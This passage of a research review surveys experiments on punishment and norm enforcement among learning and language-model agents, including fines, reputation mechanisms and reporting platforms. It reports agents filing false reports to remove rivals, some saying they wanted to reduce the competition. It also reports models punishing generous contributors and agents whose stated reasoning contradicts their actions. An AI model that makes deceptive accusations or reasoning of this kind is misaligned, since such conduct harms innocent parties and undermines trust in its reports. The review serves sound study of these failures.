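This comparison is weak evidence against the original agent. Tang and colleagues ran it and had an interest in its outcome. They cite Yaman and colleagues for the norm-classifier agent, but that model has no classifier and no pseudo-reward. Tang's description fits the agent of Vinitsky and colleagues much better, so the citation is probably a mistake. But Tang and colleagues do not give the size of the pseudo-reward or say whether the classifier stopped learning at some point, and Vinitsky's results show that this can decide whether a norm survives.

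The other method comes from Schmid and colleagues, whose agents collect the fines they impose. In the Snowdrift, Stag hunt and Foraging games, these agents earned less than ordinary learners. Tang and colleagues attribute this to pseudo-rewards that distracted the agents from the task. In Schmid and colleagues' original method, however, the reward for punishing is the fine, not a pseudo-reward.

Such payments worked well in the simpler games that Schmid and colleagues designed them for. In their 64-agent game, many agents at first defected while penalizing defection in others, but after about 500 rounds, cooperating while penalizing defection became the prevailing strategy. In a separate test with 16 agents, those that could penalize earned more late in training than those that could not, whatever the mix of the two. A self-interested agent therefore had reason to punish even without an outside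 bonus.

The difference may come from what counts as an action. In a public goods game, an agent that fines defection is fining a kind of behaviour. On a grid, the actions are moves such as "left" or "up", and whether a move is harmful depends on where the coins, the snow or the other agents are. An agent can then collect the most fines by guessing its neighbours' most likely moves and avoid the most fines by moving unpredictably, neither of which has much to do with cooperating.

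Tang and colleagues call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that punishing directly rewards the punisher. But their method avoids the need for such a reward only by giving agents no choice about whether to punish. In public goods experiments, people bore a real cost for punishing and were free not to punish, and each approach drops one of these conditions.

### Penalties that teach agents to stand still

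A penalty can teach the wrong lesson even when it falls only on real offenders. In the NormGym benchmark, where language models had to learn a hidden rule, Li and colleagues also trained simpler reinforcement learners from scratch, using a separate network for each of the 50 rules. Each network trained for a million steps. An agent earned 10 points for each of two goals, such as reaching a seat and then leaving. It lost 0.1 points per step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for each rule violation.

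They then trained the same kinds of networks without the penalties for collisions and violations. The table shows results in the familiar café, with partial completion counted as half a success.

| Network | Penalties | Task success | Both goals reached without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Off | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Fully connected | On | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | Off | 98.3% | 8.7% |
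| Convolutional | On | 16.0% | 12.7% |

For the fully connected network, the penalties nearly eliminated task success and increased full success from 10 to 12 of the 150 test episodes. For the convolutional network, full success rose from 13 to 19, which is hardly more convincing.

Li and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to wait. With penalties on, both networks chose to wait in about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. The payoffs make this sensible for an agent that doesn't know the rule. It scores −23 points if it reaches both goals in 30 steps but breaks the rule twice on the way, compared with −20 if it stands still for a whole 200-step training episode.

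In one test, agents gained 6 points for every step towards the goal and lost 6 for every step away from it, to encourage them to move. Task success rose to 39.0% for the fully connected network and 54.7% for the convolutional one, but full success hardly changed for the fully connected network and fell to 7.3% for the convolutional one. The agents' reluctance to move was therefore only part of the problem, as they had also not learned which actions broke the rule.

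Both penalties changed together in the experiment, so we cannot tell how much of the damage came from enforcing the rule. The agents may have waited partly to avoid collisions, although nearly two thirds of the test episodes with penalties still included one. Köster's agents also faced large penalties and learned to avoid the taboo berries, but they had far more training and plenty of other berries to eat. A penalty is more likely to redirect behaviour when the learner can easily find an acceptable alternative. In a public goods game, where doing nothing is the offence, an agent could not avoid the penalty by standing still.

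### Fines without a punisher

*LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the punisher altogether. It places 40,000 learners on a grid, where each plays public goods games in five overlapping groups of five. The environment fines every defector an amount *f* for each of its four neighbours that cooperates, and no agent pays to impose the fine.

A contributor puts 1 point into each of the five pots and gets back *m*/5 from each, where *m* is the multiplier. By defecting it therefore gains 5 − *m* in total. With *k* cooperating neighbours, cooperating is better when

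*fk* > 5 − *m*.

Without fines, cooperation needs a multiplier of about 5, as the simulations showed. With *f* at 0.5, the threshold fell to about 4.3. At that multiplier an agent gains 0.7 by defecting, so the fine deters it if at least two of its neighbours cooperate. The fine is largest for a lone defector among cooperators and falls to zero among defectors, where support for a new norm is most needed. Even so, a population that started with only defectors reached full cooperation at a multiplier of 4.5, because random exploration produced the first cooperators. At 4.0, cooperation rose to about 55% and then collapsed.

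Yang and colleagues describe the fine as proportional to the damage a defector does locally. But a defector that withholds its contribution deprives each group member of the same amount, whether or not that member cooperates. The fine grows with the number of neighbours that have contributed and might count as exploited, while the harm stays the same.

Heavier fines generally made cooperation possible at lower multipliers, but the heaviest, 1.1 per cooperating neighbour, had erratic effects. Cooperation was complete at a multiplier of 3.0 and absent at 3.1, then returned at higher values. Yang and colleagues think that excessive punishment distorts the payoffs and traps learners in poor outcomes, but chance early in training is a more likely cause. The payoffs alone cannot explain the collapse at 3.1, since a higher multiplier makes defecting less profitable and two cooperating neighbours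 are enough to deter it at both multipliers.

The environment in this model never fines cooperators, never stops fining defectors and loses nothing by punishing. The model therefore shows how learners respond to a reliable authority, but not how a group could create or support one.

### When the size of rewards changes

A penalty that deters offenders now may become too small if the gain from offending grows. If the stakes in the five-agent game were ten times as high and nothing else changed, an agent would gain 4 points by withholding its contribution and lose only 2.8 to four penalties of 0.7, so defecting would become the better choice.

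*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called DRIVE, in which agents set penalties by comparing rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and a neighbour that receives one report subtracts the difference it sent from its own reward.

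In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. If a defector exploits the same partner round after round, the partner averages −3. The penalty is the difference between the partner's average and the defector's payoff, −3 − 0 = −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and its victim with 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. If all rewards triple, the difference triples too, so nobody has to adjust the penalty.

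Altmann and colleagues base their proof on this case. A single defection after long cooperation meets a much weaker response. The victim's average is then still close to −1, so the defector ends up with about −1, almost exactly what it would have earned by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that agents would react to systematic exploitation rather than isolated bad luck, but the same tolerance benefits an occasional defector.

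The experiments compared DRIVE with other methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of the Coin Game and a 12-agent harvesting game, with 20 runs of each. During training, rewards grew fivefold, shrank to less than 2% of their original size, rose in steps, or rose and fell, depending on the schedule. DRIVE maintained cooperation throughout, apart from brief dips when rewards were close to zero. When rewards stayed the same, MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, matched DRIVE in most games. When rewards changed, MATE lost much of its cooperation in all but one combination of game and schedule, and sometimes did worse than learners with no incentives.

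DRIVE agents respond to differences in reward, whatever caused them. If an agent picks an apple worth 1 point while its neighbours average 0.1, the neighbours send back a difference of −0.9, and the agent keeps only 0.1, even if it harvested responsibly. This resembles the envy in Hughes's model, except that the responding agent gains reward from the exchange instead of losing it. The method also assumes that everyone's rewards change by the same factor. If a faulty sensor doubled only one agent's readings, that agent would look like an exploiter, and its neighbours would penalize it for as long as the fault lasted.

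## Language-model agents that can fine one another

A reinforcement learner responds to a fine by updating its table or the weights of its neural network. Language models also learn by updating their weights during training, but in the experiments below the weights stay fixed. A program prompts the model for each move with a description of the game and, usually, a record of recent rounds. The model adapts only to the extent that this record changes its answer.

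A fine can work faster with language models than in Q-learning, because a model may change its behaviour after one fine, or after just reading that fines are possible. A fine can also have no effect if the record leaves it out. These experiments are therefore evidence about enforcement within one game. To learn whether training strengthens or weakens a habit of punishing, researchers would have to update the models' weights during play, as happened with Avalon-M1-Mini.

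### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a 2006 experiment in which people could choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them, and contributes up to 20 tokens to its group's pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it among the group's members. Each agent has another 20 tokens, which only members of the sanctioning group can spend. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on reward gives the target 1. The program relabels the agents every round, so they cannot single out a particular agent for what it did in earlier rounds.

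If all seven join the same group, an agent loses about 15.4 tokens by contributing all 20. One punishment token from each of the other six would take 18 from a free rider, which is enough to deter it. To achieve the same with rewards, each of the six would have to give a contributor about 2.6 tokens more than it gave a free rider. But rewards only move tokens between agents, while each punishment token destroys four, the one spent and the three taken from the target.

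| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Free riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
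| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other four models sustained cooperation. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini drifted into free riding, o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing the same moderate amount, and the other two swung between cooperation and defection. People in the 2006 experiment contributed 18.3 tokens and punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished.

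The earnings give a rough idea of how much the agents punished. An agent earns 40 tokens if nobody contributes or punishes, and each contributed token adds 0.6 to the total. With an average contribution of *C* and *z* punishment tokens per agent per round, average earnings should be

40 + 0.6*C* − 4*z*.

GPT-4o agents hardly ever punished, and they earned almost exactly the 48.2 that the formula gives. Agents running o3-mini at high effort should have earned 47.5 without punishment but earned 37.0. If punishment explains the whole shortfall, each agent assigned about 2.6 punishment tokens per round, and the group would have been better off with no contributions and no punishment.

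Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not break the punishments down by target, but the GPT-4o-mini agents must have punished moderate or generous contributors. They gained 8.9 tokens each from contributions and apparently lost 7.5 to punishment, although none of them ever contributed five tokens or fewer.

Punishment can backfire when offenders can leave, as happened with one o1-mini agent. In round 1 it joined the sanctioning group, contributed 10 tokens and kept 10. It then received 20 more for sanctions but ended the round with about −10.7, so it lost over 40 tokens in the sanctioning stage, at least half of them to punishment. Withholding 10 tokens had gained it less than 8, so the fine was large enough to deter free riding, but the agent could avoid another by leaving. In round 2 it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, and in round 3 it gave the earlier loss as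 a reason to stay there.

The cooperative models may not have needed punishment to keep cooperating. When the researchers cut the effect of a punishment token from 3 to 1, or tripled its cost, Llama-3.3-70B still contributed more than 92% of its tokens and o1-mini still mostly free rode. Contributions that stay as high under a weak penalty as under a strong one probably depend on something other than the penalty, but each variation was run only once and none removed sanctions altogether.

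The agents' stated reasons are an unreliable guide to why they acted as they did. In one round, an o1-preview agent argued for contributing all 20 tokens and then contributed 10. The comparison between reasoning models and other models is also shaky, because the models differ in many other ways, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

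### Strategies that spread by imitation

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested Boyd and Richerson's moralists in a simulated café and pub. Eight agents running Llama-3-70B eat in two groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the cheap meal is cooperation, and ordering the expensive one is defection. Each agent's prompt assigns it one of four strategies:

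- Moralists cooperate, punish defectors, and punish anyone who fails to punish.
- Punishers cooperate and punish defectors only.
- Easy-going cooperators never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, then cooperate without punishing others.

The model followed these instructions without error, but a formula determined when agents changed strategy. After each meal, an agent copies the strategy of a randomly chosen other agent with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the other agent's lead in score. An agent that is 1 point behind has a 73% chance of switching, and one that is 3 points behind has a 95% chance. The agents therefore learn by the same kind of imitation as in the older mathematical models.

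Both starting populations had two punishers and one easy-going cooperator. The table shows which strategies prevailed over ten meals.

| Loss to the punished agent | Start: 3 moralists, 2 reluctant cooperators | Start: 2 moralists, 3 reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators | Reluctant cooperators |
| 3, at a cost of 1 | Moralists and punishers | Moralists |
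| 6, at a cost of 1 | Moralists | Moralists and punishers |

When the model had to set the penalties itself, it apparently made them too mild, and reluctant cooperators took over the first population by the second meal. Explicit penalties eliminated the reluctant cooperators. Each cell is a single simulation, so the difference between penalties of 3 and 6 could easily be chance. Every run also included moralists, so it is unclear whether the metanorm was necessary or ordinary punishers would have been enough.

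Once nobody defected, moralists and punishers earned the same, so agents switched between the two at random. Vengefulness drifted for the same reason in Axelrod's game, but mutation kept bringing defectors back. The language-model agents could only copy strategies that still existed, so defectors could not return, and ten meals under those conditions are too easy a test of whether enforcement lasts.

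In an earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had language models write their own strategies for a game in which a donor gives up some units and the recipient gets twice as many. Twelve agents played 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and newcomers wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. In one version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units.

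Over ten generations, the option to punish raised the average wealth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little for GPT-4o agents and substantially lowered the wealth of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, which was clearly excessive, while GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Five runs contain about 7,200 encounters, so the Claude agents punished only about four times. Their improvement must have come from the threat of punishment or from chance, which is possible because the five runs differed widely.

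### A shared lake with rules set by vote

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), ten agents fish in a lake that can hold 300 fish. They are not told how actions lead to payoffs. In each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish, may pay to punish another, proposes a policy for the community and votes on the proposals. It also sees how hard others fished and how well they did. An agent dies if its balance falls below zero, and the run ends at the first death or when the fish stock collapses.

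The fish regrow fastest when the lake is half full, producing 15 new fish per round in the experiment's harsh environment and 45 in its rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per agent. Agents that fish too little can starve, so restraint is not always the right policy.

In the rich lake, deepseek-r1 groups often survived to the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups typically lasted about 30 rounds. Deepseek-r1 is a reasoning model, so this is evidence against a general link between reasoning and failure to cooperate. In the harsh lake, the only statistically clear difference was between GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

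Voting helped groups survive longer than learning from their peers' results did. Across three models, groups that could vote but not learn from peers survived an average of 27.1 rounds. Those that could learn from peers but not vote lasted 17.6 rounds, and those that could do neither lasted 16.2. Among agents whose prompts initially gave them selfish attitudes, voting alone raised survival to 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish agents who see one another's results may copy those who do well in the short term.

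How much punishment contributed to cooperation is unknown, because Gupta and colleagues switched it off only in a companion simulation with rule-based agents, where cooperation collapsed soon afterwards. They also list the cost of punishing as zero. If this also applied to the language models, they faced no second-order free-rider problem.

Enforcement can do harm when a group's policy is mistaken. In published examples from the rich lake, groups running deepseek-r1 and GPT-4o both began with a policy of fishing at maximum effort, mistakenly believing it was sustainable. The deepseek-r1 group cut its target to 0.6 by round 10. The GPT-4o group moved to 0.9 or lower by round 10 and to 0.6 or lower by round 30. Under the first policy, punishing an agent for fishing less would have kept the group from a better rule. Punishing an agent for planting red in the blue fields of Vinitsky's experiment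 is a similar case. The program does not check catches against the policy, so each agent judges violations for itself.

### Fines for the highest contributors

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, examined which agents get punished. The draft uses the rules of the 16-city experiment and six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The targeting slopes in the table measure how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive slope means punishment fell mainly on high contributors.

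| Model size (billions of parameters) | Change in final contribution when punishment is possible | Targeting slope, round 1 | Targeting slope, all rounds | Correlation between punishment received and punishment dealt next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 1.41 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −2.32 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | −1.97 | −0.54 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
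| 14 | −2.18 | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.51 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Punishment did not raise contributions at any model size. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models punished high contributors from the first round, while the 32-billion model mainly punished low contributors. The 7-billion model punished low contributors in round 1 but mostly high contributors over the whole game.

Among people, revenge is the most likely motive for punishing contributors. It cannot explain the first-round pattern in the two models, because nobody has punished anyone before round 1. Revenge should also make agents punish more after a round in which they were punished more, but the correlations are close to zero.

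The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the punishment prompt printed in the draft lists only the current round's contributions. An agent deciding whom to punish has no record of having been punished, so it could not retaliate. Revenge is therefore an unlikely cause of the punishments in this experiment, but the same models might retaliate if the prompt listed earlier fines.

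Teo suggests that the models react to whichever contributor stands out most. They may also have misunderstood the task, for example by treating the points as a reward or by matching large contributions with large numbers. Asking the models to explain in their own words what a point does to its target would help test for such a misunderstanding.

Contributions did not rise with the 32-billion model, even though contributing may have been slightly better for an agent on average. If the slope counts punishment points, each of which removes 3 tokens, an agent that withheld one token gained 0.6 tokens but could expect to lose about 0.75 to extra punishment. The agents may not have noticed this incentive, which they would have had to work out from their own earnings and the others' contributions.

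These results need replication before anyone relies on them. They come from one author's working draft and one model family, and the tables give no margins of error. The main figures come from prompts that called the penalty a "deduction". With the same payoffs, final contributions at 14 billion parameters ranged from 5.9 tokens when the prompt used the word "points" to 10.7 when it used "punishment", a wider gap than that between games with and without punishment. At 7 billion parameters, the word "fee" brought contributions slightly above the level without punishment.

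Teo also warns that the targeting slope changed substantially with the wording, and presents the slope as a secondary observation. The program recorded a zero whenever it could not read a model's answer, so the results understate the amount of punishment. The draft is reasonable evidence that some models can punish contributors without provocation, but it does not establish which models do so or how often.

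*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similar failure of punishment in a wider range of small open models. In a four-player game where 1 point spent on punishment removes 3 from the target, the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of nine models, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell more in models that spent more on punishment (rank correlation −0.84). Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

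The correlation does not show which came first, since falling contributions could also provoke punishment. Several models contributed nearly everything by the last round even without punishment, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions but could do a lot of harm. Bin Tareaf also found that small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma without punishment, reversing the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

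### Who should enforce the rules

Prompts can also change how willing a model is to punish. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), GPT-4o agents without assigned personalities punished a selfish player every time. Among agents given personalities in a more elaborate design, 64.8% punished when others could see their choice and 48.9% when others could not. The audience made punishment more common, but the agents may have been imitating what people do in such experiments.

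Language models seem to prefer a central enforcer when they design the rules themselves. In 30 runs of *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should adopt, and none proposed that members pay to punish one another. They often proposed penalties that an overseer or the simulation would administer. An evolutionary search over possible rules did produce a rule for peer punishment.

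Central arrangements may also work better. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace experiment with 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade outperformed costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. In the paper's own experiments, preventing violations also worked better than punishing them. A guarantee removes the gain from cheating, so the market no longer depends on agents' willingness to punish or their choice of targets, though it does need a mediator that both sides can trust.

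## False reports in systems where agents police one another

On many online platforms, users can report one another, and the platform removes accounts that break the rules. Unlike the language-model agents that spent tokens on fines, an accuser gives up nothing to file a report and may gain a great deal if the platform removes a rival. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this kind of enforcement on language-model agents that compete for rewards. A false report accuses an agent that has broken no rule. If the platform acts on it, the punishment is unjust and severe, because the target loses all its future rewards.

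### Three competitive settings

| Setting | What an agent does each round | Reward | Rules adapted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Writes a post to promote its assigned product | Number of 64 simulated users who choose its post | Meta's advertising policies |
| Competing chatbots | Answers the same request as a randomly drawn opponent | 1 point if most of five simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
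| Shared fishery | Catches up to 100 fish from a common lake | Number of fish caught | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran every combination of setting and enforcement rule eight times with different random seeds. In any round, an agent could report any number of others, with a reason for each. Agents could see who had lost their place but not who had reported them, so they could not take revenge on a particular accuser.

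Half the agents were meant to comply with the rules and half were not. For the main runs, Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned the non-compliant agents' model on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code. None of the examples concerned reports or rivals, but such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. In other runs, they used prompts instead of fine-tuning. One prompt told agents to do whatever it took to win but didn't mention enforcement. Two others encouraged agents, more or less openly, to misuse enforcement.

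GPT-5-mini read each agent's three most recent rounds, including its written reasoning, to decide whether the agent had really broken a rule. An agent with one clear violation counted as an offender for the whole run. Ye and Steinhardt checked these verdicts against those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which read full transcripts. The two models agreed on 89% of agents in the marketing setting, 81% in the chatbot setting and 82% in the fishery. GPT-5-mini missed 20–24% of the offenders that GPT-5.4 found, so some of the agents counted as wrongfully removed were probably real offenders.

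Some agents in the compliant half broke rules too. GPT-5.4 found violations by 335 of 480 fishery agents. If half of these agents were designed not to comply, at least 95 of the other 240 broke a rule.

### Removing everyone who is reported

Under the simplest rule, any report removes its target. In the marketing and chatbot settings, this rule removed compliant agents about as fast as offenders. The fine-tuned agents filed mostly false reports there, although nobody had trained or told them to, and some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to reduce the competition. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, and compliant agents lasted longer. Ye and Steinhardt found the same contrast when they repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

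The payoffs may explain the false reports. In the marketing setting with 32 agents, the 64 simulated users give each agent an average of two votes per round. Removing any one agent raises the others' average to about 2.06, whether or not that agent had broken a rule. A selfish agent's best target is therefore a popular rival.

In the fishery, agents usually gain most by removing an offender. The lake holds up to 3,000 fish and regrows fastest when half full, by 0.3 × 1,500 × 0.5 = 225 fish per round, so sixteen agents could take about 14 fish each indefinitely. Removing an agent that takes the maximum leaves the others 100 more fish per round, compared with 14 for an agent that keeps to this limit. Agents can see each other's catches, so they can tell who is overfishing.

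Agents punish accurately when they gain only by punishing real offenders. The poisonous-berry experiment met this condition because agents lost points for punishing anyone else. The fishery met it only partly, because agents lost nothing by reporting a compliant fisher and still gained a little. When prompts told agents to win no matter what, the simplest rule did slightly worse in the fishery than removing agents at random. Deliberately hostile agents could end the fishery within three rounds by getting most of the others removed.

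It is less clear that the agents weighed these gains. In the marketing setting, removing one rival benefits an average agent about 17 times as much with 16 agents as with 64, yet the rate of false reports hardly changed. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may be worthwhile whenever they are possible, or that current models do not adjust to the strength of the competition. Both explanations fit, because when a false report has no downside for the agent making it, even a small gain makes it worthwhile.

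### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simplest rule, which they call Naive, with four others. All five rely on voluntary reports and punish by removal.

Checked adds a judge, a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) that reads the rules, the accuser's reason and the accused agent's last three rounds of actions, but not that agent's private reasoning. The platform removes the accused only if the judge finds a clear violation. However, every report requires a check, and an agent whose report fails can file another.

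Backfire removes the accuser when the judge rejects a report. In theory, this strongly deters false reports. With 32 equally popular agents in the marketing setting, an accuser gains about 0.06 votes per round if its false report succeeds, but loses the two votes it would otherwise have received if the report fails. A false report is therefore worth the risk only if the judge would accept it about 97% of the time. But an honest agent that makes one mistaken report is also removed.

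RepVote gives each agent a reliability score, or reputation, based on its past reports:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

Here *v* is the number of an agent's reports that the judge upheld and *f* is the number that the judge rejected. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, the judge examines the target, and the platform removes it if the report is valid. The platform then updates the reputation of every agent whose report contributed and resets the suspicion score to zero. One report from a new agent is enough to start a check, but less reliable agents must repeat the accusation or have support from others.

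EscRepVote works the same way but makes each false report count for more than the last. The first adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second 6 and the third 9, so that

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

Suppose that an agent files three false reports and then six accurate ones, and that the judge gets all nine right.

| Record so far | Reputation under RepVote | Reputation under EscRepVote |
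|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 false | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 false | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 3 false, 6 accurate | 0.67 | 0.30 |

After three false reports, an agent can still start a check under RepVote by accusing the same target in two rounds, but under EscRepVote it would need seven rounds. To regain its starting reputation, it needs six accurate reports under RepVote and 36 under EscRepVote.

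Escalation matters because an agent could otherwise offset false reports with accurate ones. Under RepVote, an agent that files two accurate reports for every false one can keep its reputation at 2/3 or higher forever. Over 300 reports, it can file 100 false ones and stay above that threshold, compared with only nine under EscRepVote. Tripling the weight of every false report without escalation would not be enough, because an agent whose reports were half false would settle at a reputation of 0.25 and keep some influence.

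The same escalation gradually silences honest agents. If an agent reports only real offenders but the judge wrongly rejects one report in ten, the agent's reputation under EscRepVote is about 0.51 after 50 reports, 0.36 after 100 and 0.11 after 500. Under RepVote it would approach 0.9. This is unlikely to matter much in 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would need some way to discount old rejections.

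Tolerating some mistaken reports can protect honest agents. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where satisfied customers sometimes complained by mistake. Honest sellers kept 89% of their sales when every complaint counted against them, and all of their sales when the platform ignored complaints up to roughly the expected rate of mistakes.

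### Removal rates

Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of offenders and the share of innocent agents that each mechanism had removed throughout each run. Their summary score compares these shares. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than random removal, and a score of 2 means that, averaged over the range of wrongful removals observed, the share of offenders removed was twice the share of innocents. The table gives the scores for the fine-tuned agents and for agents with the prompt that most openly encouraged misuse.

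| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Marketing, open misuse | Chatbots, open misuse | Fishery, open misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
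| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

No mechanism worked best in every case. Backfire was best against open misuse, because agents that filed many false reports were soon removed. Against the fine-tuned chatbots, it did worse than random removal. It also removes honest agents whenever they make a mistake or the judge wrongly rejects their report, and those losses do not shrink when offenders file fewer false reports.

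EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of offender. In the marketing setting with agents told to win at any cost, it had removed the same share of offenders as Backfire by the end, but only about half as many innocent agents. It can be slower to remove offenders because it never removes an agent for making a false report and has to wait for others to report that agent. It looks like the safest of the five for a platform that does not know what kind of misuse to expect.

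The scores don't measure how many offenders remain. A mechanism that steadily removes 4% of offenders and 1% of innocents leaves nearly every offender in place but scores 4, while one that removes 80% of offenders and 40% of innocents scores 2. The rankings are also uncertain. In a separate test with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote scored 3.40 in the marketing setting with fine-tuned agents, compared with 2.76 in the table. That difference is larger than EscRepVote's lead over RepVote in that setting.

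The improvement probably came from ignoring bad reports rather than deterring them. The agents' instructions mentioned that a report could get its target banned, but did not mention any penalty for a false report. Agents also were not told whether the judge had upheld their reports. An agent could not know that its reputation had collapsed, so the escalating penalty could not deter it.

### Judges, newcomers and rare offenders

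The platform in these simulations supplies the rules and an impartial judge that sometimes makes mistakes. Dasgupta and Musolesi's reinforcement learners had reputations that were always accurate, whereas here the accuracy of a reputation depends on the accuracy of the judge. Each false report that the judge upholds removes an innocent agent and raises the accuser's reputation, which makes its next accusation more powerful.

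*Guardrails Between Agents* tested a dishonest judge in a simulated town where agents belonged to three organisations. One organisation hosted the platform, and its scripted software protected its own agents and filed false reports against the others. The host upheld all 55 false reports and none of the 42 complaints that agents filed. When every organisation kept and checked its own copy of the record, none of the 55 succeeded. The designers of that record system ran the experiment and chose the methods of cheating, so it tests one kind of dishonesty under favourable conditions. The experiment does show that better scoring of accusers cannot help if the host decides which accusations are true.

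The same experiments suggest that removing an agent has an advantage over lighter penalties. In a version with an honest judge, one agent received 54 of 57 sanctions and still committed 86% of all crimes, typically offending again within an hour of simulated time. Its prompt told it to create conflict, and the sanctions did not change that. Removal stops such an agent whether or not it learns anything, but it also harms an innocent target much more than a lighter penalty would.

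A removed agent stays out only if it cannot return under another name. Under EscRepVote, one false report cuts an agent's reputation from 0.67 to 0.33, and the agent needs six accurate reports to recover. If it could open a new account, it would return to 0.67 immediately. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice and conclude that reputation disciplines agents only weakly when they can easily replace their identity and quickly rebuild their reputation. A deposit that agents forfeit for misconduct can strengthen the deterrent, though it also makes honest participation more expensive.

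Half the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's populations were non-compliant, which makes every mechanism look better than it would if offenders were rarer. A mechanism might remove 40% of offenders and 20% of innocent agents. If half the population are offenders, two thirds of the agents it removes are guilty. If only 5% are offenders, about one in ten of those removed is guilty. A platform with few offenders would therefore need a much more accurate judge to keep most of its punishment just.

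The mix of models also affects how many reports there are to judge. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with a cheating colleague and wrote a final report. Two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87–97% of their reports, while the other models did so in 0–20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference. A platform that relied on voluntary reports could miss most offences because its agents ran on models that seldom report anyone.

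### Coordinated accusers

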